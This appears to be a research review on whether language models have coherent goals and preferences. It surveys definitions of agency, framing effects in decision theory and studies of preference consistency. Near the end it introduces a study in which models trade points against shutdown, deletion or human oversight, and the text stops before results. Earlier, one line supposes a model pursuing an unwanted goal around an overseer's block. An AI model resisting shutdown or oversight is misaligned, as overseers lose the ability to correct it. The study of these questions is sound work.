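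This verdict depends on treating the added sentence as information about a new situation. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned through reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, because it is frozen once training ends. The training process is the agent, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Similarly, a thermostat won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but a thermostat together with its designers would. A language model's weights are frozen too, so on a strict reading the model isn't an agent. But Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because it is easy to tell a human, in ordinary language, that an action now has different consequences. A language model can be told in the same way, so it seems arbitrary to count this for humans but not for language models.

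They acknowledge that the verdict depends on which variables the tester includes. Prompt-dependence also makes testing harder. Their proof that the method finds the right agents assumes that agents always choose optimally and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. A model with order effects may switch because the added sentence made the prompt longer or put the word "spreadsheet" nearer the end. Testers would have to describe the new consequences in many wordings and compare the model's answers with those it gives when the added sentence is equally long but doesn't change the consequences.

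Even with perfect experiments, Kenton and colleagues' procedure can miscount agents. When a human and a robot have the same utility, it attributes all of their decisions to one agent. It would presumably also count a user and an assistant that fully adopted the user's goals as one agent.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

Other definitions base agency on how well goals predict behaviour. *Discovering Agents* summarises a 2018 proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues that an agent is a system whose behaviour an observer can compress using an objective function. For example, a mouse is an agent if "it wants the cheese" can replace a long list of its movements. The alternative is a mechanical description, which connects inputs to outputs without mentioning a goal.

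Suppose a model makes ten choices between the sonnet and the spreadsheet, with the sonnet first in five of them, and always picks whichever comes first. Under the mechanical description "it picks the first task, with a 10% error rate", these choices have a probability of 0.9¹⁰. Under the goal-based description "it wants the sonnet, with a 10% error rate", they have a probability of 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵. The choices are 9⁵, or 59,049, times more probable under the mechanical description. If the model had picked the sonnet all ten times, its choices would have been more probable under the goal-based description by the same factor.

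Prompt-dependence matters on this definition because it makes a goal-based description either less accurate or longer. Someone describing the sonnet model has to add that it has a different goal when prompted to act as an accountant. The addition is useful if the accountant's goal predicts many choices, but not if each new wording needs its own goal.

Kenton and colleagues raise two difficulties with the definition. A single yes-or-no decision already has such a short description that no goal can shorten it. The definition also covers only what a system actually does, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent, since the rock behaves just as something would if it wanted to block the water.

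*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, connects this approach to his argument. It accepts that every object maximises some utility function, but argues that if modelling something as a maximiser is a good idea, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the modeller. Nobody would model the beeping toy this way, because they would need to know when it beeps before they could write down the function. The drawback is that agency becomes relative to the observer, since someone who could calculate a language model's every output would not need to attribute goals to it.

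*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, turns predictability into a number. Choose a utility function U. For each level of expected utility that a system could attain, take the policy that reaches this level while being otherwise as random as possible. These are the maximum-entropy policies for U. The system's goal-directedness is how much better the best of them predicts its choices than blind guessing does. For a single choice among n options it comes to

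MEG(π) = max over q of Σₐ π(a) · log₂( q(a) / (1/n) ),

where π(a) is the probability that the system chooses option a, and q ranges over the maximum-entropy policies. The score is never negative, because blind guessing is itself one of these policies. With two options the highest possible score is 1.

If U is 1 for a sonnet and 0 for a spreadsheet, a default assistant that always picks the sonnet scores 1, and one that picks it 90% of the time scores about 0.53. Now suppose that half of all conversations use the default prompt, where the model always picks the sonnet, and half use the accountant prompt, where it always picks the spreadsheet. The maximum-entropy policies for U ignore the prompt, so none of them predicts these choices better than guessing, and the score is 0. If U instead rewards the task that suits the current character, the score is 1, so the same model can count as fully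 goal-directed or not at all, depending on which goal the tester chooses.

If the tester may ask about any goal, Shah's problem returns, because a function that rewards exactly what the toy does would give the toy a perfect score. So this measure also requires someone to decide in advance what the goal can be about.

A system that minimizes U can score as highly as one that maximizes it. For example, the accountant, who never writes a sonnet, scores 1 for the goal of writing sonnets. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defends this by arguing that consistent failure is as unlikely to be accidental as consistent success, but mentions that one might prefer to give such a system a negative score. The negative score seems clearly better for questions about what a model will try to do.

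### Searching for the best option

Someone could predict a system's behaviour perfectly without knowing how the system produces it. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed a definition based on that process. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective function that it explicitly represents. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because it keeps water in without searching for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues were defining optimisers rather than agents, but many people who worry about AI agents have this sort of goal pursuit in mind.

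If an agent must explicitly represent its utility function, the toy does not count as one, because it stores no function over histories. Shah himself expects that a system maximising an explicitly represented utility function would usually behave in a goal-directed way, because such a function has to be fairly simple.

Prompt-dependence matters little here, because a program that searches for the cheapest route today and the fastest tomorrow is searching both times. The more important question is whether a language model searches at all. When it answers "sonnet" in a single token, it may be evaluating the two tasks the user named, which is hardly a search. When it writes out five possible routes to Leeds, compares the fares and picks the cheapest, it seems to search, provided that the comparison determines the choice. A commenter on DragonGod's post noted that one can always wrap a mind in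 a loop that evaluates plans. Software built around a language model could therefore meet the definition even if the model alone didn't.

The definition is both too broad and too narrow as a test of agency. A navigation app searches for the shortest route, but hardly anyone thinks of it as an agent. A goalkeeper who dives for a ball is trying to stop it, even though she may not search through alternatives.

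### Using available capability for a given goal

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) starts from a goal that somebody gives the model, and defines goal-directedness as the model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". This differs from how well the model does the task. If a model can't read a timetable, its failure to find the cheapest train doesn't show how hard it was trying. But a model isn't using all of its ability for the goal if it checks only three of ten timetables when asked for the cheapest train, though it reads each one correctly when asked about them separately.

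Everitt and colleagues therefore used subtasks to estimate what each model could do, and compared this with its performance on larger tasks that combined the same abilities. The tasks involved gathering information, making a mental effort and carrying out plans. They found that a model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and only moderately sensitive to prompts meant to affect its motivation. Most models were not fully goal-directed. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the finding may not hold for current ones, but the method would still apply.

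This definition requires some dependence on the prompt. A model that receives the accountant's instructions and then works on a sonnet is failing to pursue the goal it was given. Prompt-dependence counts against a model only when something irrelevant, such as the order of two sentences, leads the model to use less of its ability. The results suggest that the tested models were partly goal-directed, and that their level of goal-directedness was a fairly stable trait even if their preferences between tasks were not.

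A high score indicates something closer to diligence than to agency. A pocket calculator would score high because it uses its full capacity on any sum entered. A bored student who could solve the homework but goes swimming instead has goals of her own, yet she would score close to zero on the goal her teacher set. A model that refuses a harmful request would also score low. So a low score can mean either that a system has no goals or that it has different ones, and a tester needs other evidence to tell which.

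### Transition probabilities instead of goals

Lydia Nottingham proposes to give up goals and describe a model by the probabilities with which it moves from one state to the next. In a Markov chain these depend on the current state alone:

P(next state | all states so far) = P(next state | current state)

If we treat a language model's whole context as its state, the model satisfies this exactly, because it computes the next token from that context alone. Prompt-dependence is then no longer puzzling, because the default prompt and the accountant prompt put the model in different states, and nothing requires the probabilities in one state to agree with those in another.

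Researchers can't give a complete description of this kind, though. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts, and no context recurs within a conversation, because each new token makes it longer. Researchers therefore have to group contexts, for example by whether they list the sonnet first or second. They could then report that a model picks the sonnet 88% of the time when it is listed first and 27% when it is listed second, as in the earlier calculation.

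Those two figures contain as much information as the description "it mildly prefers the sonnet and favours whatever comes first". With more tasks, a description of preferences needs fewer numbers than a table of probabilities. Ten tasks make 90 ordered pairs, so the table needs 90 entries. The description needs only ten numbers: nine for how strongly the model favours each other task relative to the sonnet, and one for the advantage of coming first. If the ten numbers reproduce the 90 entries, as they roughly should for a model like those Buchanan and Foster tested, a researcher who reports only the table has left out a pattern in the model's behaviour.

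Nottingham's concern is partly practical, because people who deploy a model need something close to a guarantee about what it will do with the inputs it will receive. Nottingham thinks this is easiest to achieve by starting with a tightly restricted range of inputs and widening it very gradually. This is sensible advice for a model that sorts invoices, and following it doesn't require settling whether the model has goals. One reader of the proposal objected that utility functions are a poor fit because models are trained on random text and short snippets of people acting, rather than on complete sequences of actions by a rational agent, and not because of the number of states. If that is right, training models differently could change the fit.

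Descriptions of a model's goals are hardest to replace when the model carries out a long task in untested conditions. Suppose a model is booking a train to Leeds and the railway's website goes down. Someone who knows that it is trying to get the user to Leeds by noon can predict that it will look for another site or consider a coach, even if no earlier context resembled this one. A table of transition probabilities supports that prediction only if it already includes a similar failure. Knowing the goal also helps when the model is pursuing something its user doesn't want. If an overseer blocks one way of achieving it, the goal helps to predict what the model will try next.

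## Whether a prompt changes the options or only their description

The default assistant chooses the sonnet and the accountant chooses the spreadsheet, but these choices conflict only if both prompts offer the same two options. A test of coherence therefore needs a rule for when two options are the same, and the choices alone don't provide one.

### Broome's problem

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, examines an argument by the philosopher John Broome about a man called Maurice. When Maurice can go to Rome or stay at home, he stays at home. He chooses Rome over mountaineering, but mountaineering over staying at home. His preferences seem to form a cycle. Maurice explains, however, that staying at home makes him look like a coward only if he could have gone mountaineering. Home is then two outcomes, and his ranking has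 no cycle:

home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering

Redescribing outcomes in this way is often right. In an example by the economist Amartya Sen, a guest takes one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. The guest picks a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and a small apple over a big one. Taking the big apple and leaving the host the small one would be rude, and it is sensible to care about being rude.

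If we count a task as a different outcome whenever the alternative is different, no cycle of preferences can arise. Three tasks allow three pairwise choices, which would then involve six outcomes, each appearing in only one choice. Transitivity would therefore rule out no pattern of choices. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović criticises attempts to save the axioms in this way.

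Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it isn't rational to care about looking like a coward, then staying home counts as a single outcome and Maurice's preferences are cyclic. Broome also suggests a variant in which Maurice may distinguish the two outcomes but must be indifferent between them unless he could rationally prefer one.

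Both versions of the remedy rely on a standard from outside the choices. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, uses this against the view, associated with David Hume, that preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with one another. He argues that people who hold this view can't use the remedy, because they can't call any single preference irrational, and that without it their demand for consistency rules nothing out.

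Coherence-based definitions of agency have the same problem, since we can't tell from a model's choices alone that even a task's place in a list isn't worth caring about. An agent with strange enough desires could fail the test while consistently pursuing what it wanted.

Mamou thinks Broome asks too much of decision theory. Any description of a decision is assumed to include everything the chooser cares about, and the theory only requires consistency under that description. Maurice may claim that the list of three outcomes is complete, or that the list of four is, but not both. Mamou would leave the choice between them to a separate theory of representation, which still has to be developed. This saves transitivity, but it doesn't tell a tester which list to use for a language model. Rubinstein and Salant point out in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008) that a decision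 maker's way of perceiving an object need not be objective, so the tester's own list isn't automatically the right one.

The philosopher James Dreier proposes a standard that depends on what the chooser cares about. Maurice's redescription is legitimate if he cares how an option relates to the alternative he turned down, but if he simply hadn't noticed the cycle, his preferences are irrational. Testers can check for something similar in a model by offering it "a sonnet in an accountant's voice" and "a sonnet in your usual voice" in the same prompt. If it consistently prefers the same one regardless of which is listed first, that is some evidence that the voice is part of what it values.

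Mamou objects that such questions can miss the feature the chooser cares about. A woman might have the same cyclic preferences as Maurice because Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Asking her about mountaineering wouldn't reveal this. A prompt has a great many features a chooser might care about, and testers would have to ask about every one.

### Choice from a menu in a frame

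Economists can postpone this question by recording the frame separately from the options. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) write c(A, f) for the option that someone picks from the menu A in the frame f. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a similar approach in papers from 2007 and 2009. Dalton and Ghosal note that these papers refer to "ancillary conditions" instead of frames.

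In the simplest version, each frame has its own utility function, and the chooser picks the option that scores highest on it. Suppose a model makes these three choices:

| Frame | Utility of sonnet | Utility of spreadsheet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which would you rather do?", sonnet first | 1 | 0 | Sonnet |
| "Which would you rather do?", spreadsheet first | 0 | 1 | Spreadsheet |
| "Pick a task", sonnet first | 1 | 0 | Sonnet |

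Using a separate utility function for each frame explains all three choices, but it would explain any other choices too, since it fits all eight patterns that two options and three frames allow. It also predicts nothing about a fourth frame, in which the user writes "Pick a task" and lists the spreadsheet first. Someone who notices that the model always picked the first task would predict the spreadsheet, but only by comparing the frames. The approach can rule out patterns of choice only when there are more than two options. With three tasks, choices between pairs can form eight patterns within each frame, and no utility function fits the two that are cycles.

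Some of a model's preferences may hold in every frame. The table shows no such preference between the sonnet and the spreadsheet. But if the user adds a sonnet with a misspelt title, and the model picks the correct sonnet over it in all three frames, that preference holds in every frame. Bernheim and Rangel use a similar relation, in which one option beats another if the chooser never picks the other when both are available, whatever the menu or frame. Preferences that hold in every frame are roughly those that Paleka calls strong. They usually leave many pairs unranked, so they violate completeness and no utility function can fully represent them.

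The preferences that survive changes in how options are presented can leave out much of what is stable about a chooser. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a consumer multiplies the weight he gives each product by the number of advertisements for it, and picks the product with the highest result. Any product can win with enough advertising, so no preference between products survives, although the weights never change. Similarly, if a model slightly prefers writing sonnets but strongly favours the first task listed, no preference between the tasks survives reordering.

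In another example, a man picks his favourite option in a good mood and his least favourite in a bad one. He never picks the middle option when all three are available, but when choosing between two, he picks it over the worst in a good mood and over the best in a bad mood. No preference between two options holds in both moods, so preferences that do hold in both can't explain why he avoids the middle option when he has all three. A model that switches between a kind persona and a cruel one could behave the same way.

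Which preferences survive also depends on which prompts count as frames. If a tester counts the instruction "Answer B whatever the question" as a frame and the model obeys it, no preference survives, but the model's obedience isn't evidence that it lacks preferences. Salant and Rubinstein exclude such cases by defining a frame as information that affects choice but is "irrelevant in the rational assessment of the alternatives". In their example, a matchmaker has to choose a man for a particular woman. The woman isn't a frame, because matching the same man with someone else would be a different outcome. Their definition therefore requires the same outside judgement as Broome's remedy.

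### Whether a frame can be a reason

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some framing effects are rational, even when the chooser knows that two descriptions refer to the same thing. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter for his fleet to sail to Troy. Agamemnon prefers following the will of the goddess Artemis to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will means murdering his daughter. Bermúdez thinks these preferences can be rational because each description brings out something that matters about the choice.

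According to Mamou, the philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that people's preferences are driven by the properties of their options. For example, a man may want to spend an evening at the cinema even though it will disappoint his mother. A description that mentions only the film will make the evening sound better than one that mentions only his mother's disappointment.

But this shows only that Agamemnon should consider both descriptions, not that his choice should depend on which one he heard last. After considering both, he still has only one act to perform or refuse. If he can't weigh his duty to the goddess against his daughter's life, he may have no preference, which is different from having two opposite preferences and acting on whichever one somebody prompts. If he had two, anyone who could choose the description could also choose what he did. Bermúdez's defenders can answer that some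 choices are too hard to settle by a final balance of reasons, which seems plausible for Agamemnon's.

Even if Bermúdez is right, his argument would justify few of the preference reversals found in language models. "Tidy the accounts" and "hide the loss from the auditors" might describe the same task, and each would draw attention to something relevant about it, but listing a spreadsheet task before a sonnet task doesn't. Agamemnon also knows that both descriptions refer to the same act, whereas a model that sees each description in a separate conversation doesn't.

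### Four kinds of prompt

The word "prompt" covers at least four things, and an agent with stable preferences should respond to them differently.

| What the prompt does | Example | Should the choice change? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a goal | "Do whichever task will earn me more money." | Yes, if the agent wants to help the user |
| Gives information | "The totals in the spreadsheet don't match." | Yes, if this affects something the agent values |
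| Assigns a persona | "You are a brisk accountant who has no time for poetry." | Only if playing the persona serves something the agent already values |
| Rewords or reorders | The user lists the spreadsheet first. | No, unless the change carries information |

The easiest case is a prompt that gives the model new information. Suppose a model values writing the sonnet at 3, and values correcting the spreadsheet at 10 if it contains a serious error and at 0 otherwise. If the model sees a 20% chance of such an error, correcting the spreadsheet has an expected value of 2, so the model should choose the sonnet. When the user mentions that the totals don't match, the model's estimate rises to 50% and the expected value to 5. The model would now be incoherent if it didn't switch to the spreadsheet, even though its utility function hasn't changed.

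A goal can work the same way. A waiter who brings soup to one table and fish to another has the same goal at both, which is to bring each table what it ordered. If a model values doing what its user wants, an instruction gives it information about what that is. But a model might adopt whatever goal it reads, with no further aim behind it. These two models would behave alike until someone gave them an instruction that would plainly hurt the user, at which point the first should object and the second would follow it.

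Personas are harder to classify. An assistant might play the accountant because the user enjoys it, while still pursuing its usual aims. The accountant's voice is then part of the option the model chose. Or the persona might change what the model values, as the experiments on Gemma's internal valuations suggest can happen. In that case, the persona may be coherent even though the model isn't.

We could try to distinguish these cases by testing the model when staying in role would hurt the user. If the user needs the sonnet for a funeral at noon, an assistant that is only playing the accountant should drop the contempt for poetry and write it. If it refuses, that would be evidence that the persona has changed the model's values, though the model might just be bad at judging when to stop playing.

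Merely rewording or reordering the options should not change an agent's choice, but few changes do only that, because wording and order can also convey information. A user may list first the task she cares about more, and a model that picks it may be using the order as a clue to her preference. A tester can remove this clue by saying that a coin toss decided the order. If the model still favours the first task, it has an order bias. Wording is harder to control, because any sentence explaining the choice of words also changes the prompt. Mamou asks whether people whose answers to the disease problem seem inconsistent really are inconsistent if "be saved" and "not die" aren't equivalent descriptions. For instance, someone who reads that 200 people will be saved might wonder whether some of the others will survive too.

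It can also be hard to tell information from a goal. When a manager says the totals don't match, she is reporting a fact but probably also wants somebody to fix them.

### Telling a model what errors cost

Yamin and colleagues tested the effects of goals and information separately, using stylised medical cases involving structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each patient, a model estimated the probability of the condition and, separately, decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers fitted penalties for false alarms, missed cases and deferrals to the model's decisions.

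For example, suppose that the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for a deferral, and let p be the probability that the patient has the condition. The expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing the condition, 4p for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. The best policy is to diagnose the condition when p is above 50%, rule it out when p is below 12.5%, and defer in between. A model that applies this policy to its own probabilities is coherent on these questions.

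The table shows how often the models' decisions matched the best policy for a given set of costs. For the last column, the researchers included the model's own earlier probability in the prompt and refitted the costs.

| Model | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs it reported | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
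| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 85.0% |

The models appear fairly coherent in the first column, but it somewhat overstates their coherence. The researchers chose the costs to fit these decisions, and in some conditions the models deferred on almost every patient. A very low cost of deferral fits such decisions whether or not the model weighed anything.

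The models reported their own costs inaccurately. Their clearest error was exaggerating how much worse they treated a missed case than a false alarm. The costs reported by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning predicted its decisions less accurately than guessing at random among the three options, which would be right a third of the time. Asking for the costs in the context of a specific patient didn't reliably help.

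Yamin and colleagues also gave the models goals by stating in the prompt the cost of each error and each deferral. The costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount, and in a minority of settings they moved the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up close to the stated costs, Llama to overshoot them, and DeepSeek to move away from them.

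Giving the models a probability made them more decisive, as if deferring had become worse relative to making an error. This effect was less expected, because a probability should change a model's beliefs but not how it weighs deferring against making an error. It happened even when the probability was the model's own estimate, which gave it no new information.

The researchers checked this by predicting how much each model's decisions would improve with the reference probabilities, which they had calculated from patient data and clinicians' models. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26 when they assumed that only beliefs changed, and 0.75 when they also let the costs change. Some of this increase is unsurprising, because they had estimated the new costs from the same decisions whose effects they were predicting. But if the prompts had changed only the models'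 beliefs, the first correlation should have been positive.

The models could defer by answering "No" when the prompt asked whether they could make a decision about the patient. That question is partly about ability, and a doctor who has just received a risk estimate might honestly answer it differently. Adding the risk estimate may therefore have changed what deferring meant, and so changed one of the options, without changing what the models wanted.

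### Separating priorities from mistakes

If a model doesn't act on the priorities in its prompt, it may have different priorities, or it may be pursuing the prompted ones badly. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) try to distinguish these two explanations. They had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three games against a scripted partner whose rule the prompt disclosed. Players could contribute to a public good in one game, contribute to prevent a shared loss in another, and draw on a resource that might run out in the third. Their choices also affected an environmental score with no monetary value.

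The researchers described each model's preferences with a utility function. Leaving out a constant that only sets the scale, it is

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE,

where X is the model's money, Y its partner's money and E the environmental score. The weight m is for money, a is the partner's share of that weight, q is for avoiding inequality (or seeking it, if negative), and e is for the environment. The sizes of m, q and e add up to 1.

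Suppose contributing a token costs the model 0.4 and gives its partner 0.8, and that only money matters (m = 1). A selfish model (a = 0) loses 0.4 in utility and should keep the token. A model that weights both players' payoffs equally (a = 0.5) gains 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 and should contribute.

But a model that keeps its token isn't necessarily selfish. If its partner copies its last move, contributing now may earn it more in the next round, and the model may not have planned that far ahead. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the weights together with five kinds of imperfect choice: choosing inconsistently among good options, discounting later rounds, looking only one round ahead, tending to repeat or avoid the last move, and sometimes moving at random. They also repeated some scenarios ten times to see how much a model's choices varied.

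The models received personas for 23 sets of target weights, which were expressed only in words, such as an instruction to care equally about their own money and their partner's. Across all the weights, the correlation between targets and estimates was between 0.87 and 0.92, depending on the game. The match was clearest at the extremes, where personas with a target of 0 for the partner's share had an average estimate of 0.052 and those with a target of 1 had an average of 0.929.

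The models followed finer distinctions less well. The average estimated weight on money was 0.471 for personas meant to give it a weight of 1/3, and 0.484 for those meant to give it 1/2. For a persona that cared only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight was 0.985 in the game about preventing a loss, but only 0.423 in the game about a shared resource.

These departures seem to be more than careless play. When Abels and colleagues fixed the weights at their targets and attributed all the differences to imperfect choice, they predicted new decisions less well than when they also estimated the weights. A model fitted to behaviour in one game also usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as the assumption that the persona pursued its instructed priorities perfectly. Still, they acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from mistakes,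 since different combinations of the two can explain the same choices.

Without a persona, the models seemed to have different priorities inside and outside the games. In one-off choice tasks adapted from research on people, they gave roughly equal weight to their own money and their partner's, but in the games they gave almost no weight to their partner's. Failure to plan ahead can't fully explain this difference, because it remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan.

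The personas in this study were mostly goals, since they specified what to value and left the models to work out how to act. But each persona had only one wording and each game only one description, so the estimates can't distinguish a model that responded to the priority from one that responded to the wording. Researchers could test this by writing each priority in ten ways and estimating the weights separately for each wording. A model that responded to the priority should have nearly the same weights for all ten.

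## Whether measured preferences survive changes of wording and context

A stable preference should stay the same when a tester changes something irrelevant, such as the answer format, and grow stronger when the tester improves the preferred option. Language models often fail both kinds of test. But some of the failures come from researchers scoring the answers strictly, and others from changes that may not have been irrelevant.

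### Seven versions of one outcome

Mazeika and colleagues inferred coherence from choices among a fixed set of outcomes. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) examined whether the preferences hold when an outcome gets better or worse. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of outcomes from the earlier study, forming seven-rung "ladders" with the original outcome in the middle. On one ladder, a person spends ten minutes feeling a faint flicker of contentment (bottom rung), being happy (middle), or feeling happier than ever before (top).

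A badly built ladder could make a coherent model look incoherent, so human reviewers flagged 35 ladders as faulty, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked the remaining 146. Ajayi and colleagues kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 ranked its rungs in the intended order, preferred the higher rung in at least 95% of paired comparisons, and found clear faults in no more than three of the six steps. This left 100 ladders.

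In the main test, a model compared every rung with each of 30 fixed alternatives. The researchers asked about each pair ten times in each order and recorded the win rate, the share of answers that chose the rung. Each ladder and alternative therefore give a curve of seven win rates, and each model has 3,000 curves. A curve is strictly monotonic if the win rate never falls from one rung to the next:

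- Passes: 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90
- Fails: 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75, 0.90

When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of their curves against the fixed alternatives were strictly monotonic. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, the two figures were 99.0% and 41.3%. Ajayi and colleagues had already discarded the ladders that GPT-5.5 had trouble ranking, which probably raised the 97.3% figure. Even so, a figure that high makes it unlikely that the curves were non-monotonic simply because the models disagreed about which rungs were better.

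The wording of the rungs may have caused some of the reversals. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, which couldn't order amounts of human happiness against an alligator's life, chose the person less often on the fourth rung than on the third, and less often on the seventh than on the sixth. The fourth rung is the original sentence, "A human is happy for ten minutes", which is much shorter than its neighbours. The seventh is the longest and mentions tears. Testers could rewrite all seven rungs to the same length and see whether the drops remain.

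### How much a small dip counts

Strict monotonicity counts a fall of 0.02 in the win rate the same as a fall of 0.90, so a model can fail by chance. Suppose a model's true chance of choosing the rung is 40% on one rung and 50% on the next, and testers collect 20 independent answers for each. The measured win rate will still fall about 21% of the time. With six such steps in a row, the model would fail on most curves even though its preferences never reversed. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which should remove most of this randomness, and they report that win rates were usually near 0 or 1, but any small fall that remained would still count as a failure.

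They therefore added softer measures. The first, isotonic R², measures how closely a curve matches the nearest curve that moves in only one direction, with 1 being a perfect match. It averaged 0.932. The failing curve above would score 0.9996, while a curve of 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, with one complete reversal, would score 0.71. If we count every passing curve as a perfect match, the failing curves must average about 0.83. This is between the two examples, so the typical failure is more than a tiny dip but less than a complete reversal. However, the reported version is "bidirectional", so it apparently also gives a perfect score to curves that fall steadily.

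A second measure is whether a curve shows a statistically reliable trend across the rungs, and 77.2% of the curves did. For a third, the researchers fitted a formula to 80% of the rung–alternative pairs and used it to predict the rest. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the formula gives a higher probability to an answer that chose the rung than to one that didn't. The average AUC was 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the rungs. Models do respond to improvements in an outcome, but not in the orderly way that the strict test requires.

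The strict and softer measures can rank models very differently. GLM-4.5 Base, which had no post-training, had the lowest strict score (10.1%) but the second-highest isotonic R² (0.964). Ajayi and colleagues calculated its win rates from token probabilities instead of counting answers. Such win rates can take any value, so ties between rungs are rare and the slightest fall counts as a failure. The gap between its 10.1% and the Hybrid version's 79.5% is therefore poor evidence that post-training made the model more coherent.

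The strict test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A flat curve is sometimes reasonable, since a model should probably choose a cure for cancer over ten minutes of happiness on every rung. But a model would also pass if its choices didn't depend on the rungs at all. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best strict score, 80.1% with reasoning on, but only 58.0% of its curves showed a reliable trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Either Opus strongly preferred one side in many comparisons or its choices took little account of the rungs.

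Not every failure is a cycle of preferences, either. If the win rate falls from 95% to 90%, the model still usually prefers both rungs to the alternative. The random utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows such falls because each outcome has its own variance. Suppose the alternative has utility 0 with no variance, the fourth rung has mean 1 and variance 0.25, and the fifth has mean 1.2 and variance 1. The fourth rung then wins Φ(2), or 98%, of the time, and the fifth only Φ(1.2), or 88%, although its average utility is higher. The model's usual choices can form a cycle only if the win rate falls from above 50% to below it, so counting those falls would be more informative than the strict score.

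### Reasoning and size

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with and without reasoning (working through the question in writing before answering). The table gives the percentage of curves that were strictly monotonic and the percentage that had a reliable trend.

| Model | Monotonic, reasoning off | Monotonic, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
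| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

With reasoning on, the strict score rose sharply in all three GPT-5.4 models and slightly in Opus and Nemotron, but fell by almost nine points in GLM. Reliable trends became less common in all six models. This would happen if reasoning made the models more decisive, so that more of their curves stayed at 0 or 1 on every rung. Some of the improvement in the strict score may therefore come from flat curves.

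AUC also rose, by 8.9 points in Nano, 2.0 in Mini and 2.5 in the standard GPT-5.4, which is evidence of a real improvement, at least in Nano, the smallest model. The evidence isn't decisive, because the formula also uses the identity of the alternative, so AUC could rise if choices depended more on the alternative and less on the rung. The prompt also changed between conditions, from asking for only "A" or "B" to inviting the model to reason first. Reasoning probably helps, but by less than the strict scores alone suggest.

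Reasoning helped least in the domains where the models did worst. With reasoning, the share of the standard GPT-5.4's curves that were monotonic rose from 7% to 10% on religion and from 56% to 90% on life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, which are greater on religion than on whether an animal should live. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited because only one ladder on religion and four on life and species remained after the audit.

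Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that larger models were more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger standard GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, two much smaller models without a reasoning mode, scored 60.0% and 58.2%, about the same as the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. They conjecture that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, makes the small model more coherent, but acknowledge that it also makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

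### Trading points against shutdown

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, used a similar design for outcomes that affect the model itself. In their game, a model picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and is told to maximise them. In five versions, picking 3 also brings one outcome a model might want to avoid, at an intensity from 0 to 10: shutdown, deletion, human oversight, loss of computing capacity or restricted capabilities. In a sixth version, picking 2 earns the model free time. They collected 50 answers at each intensity from each of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

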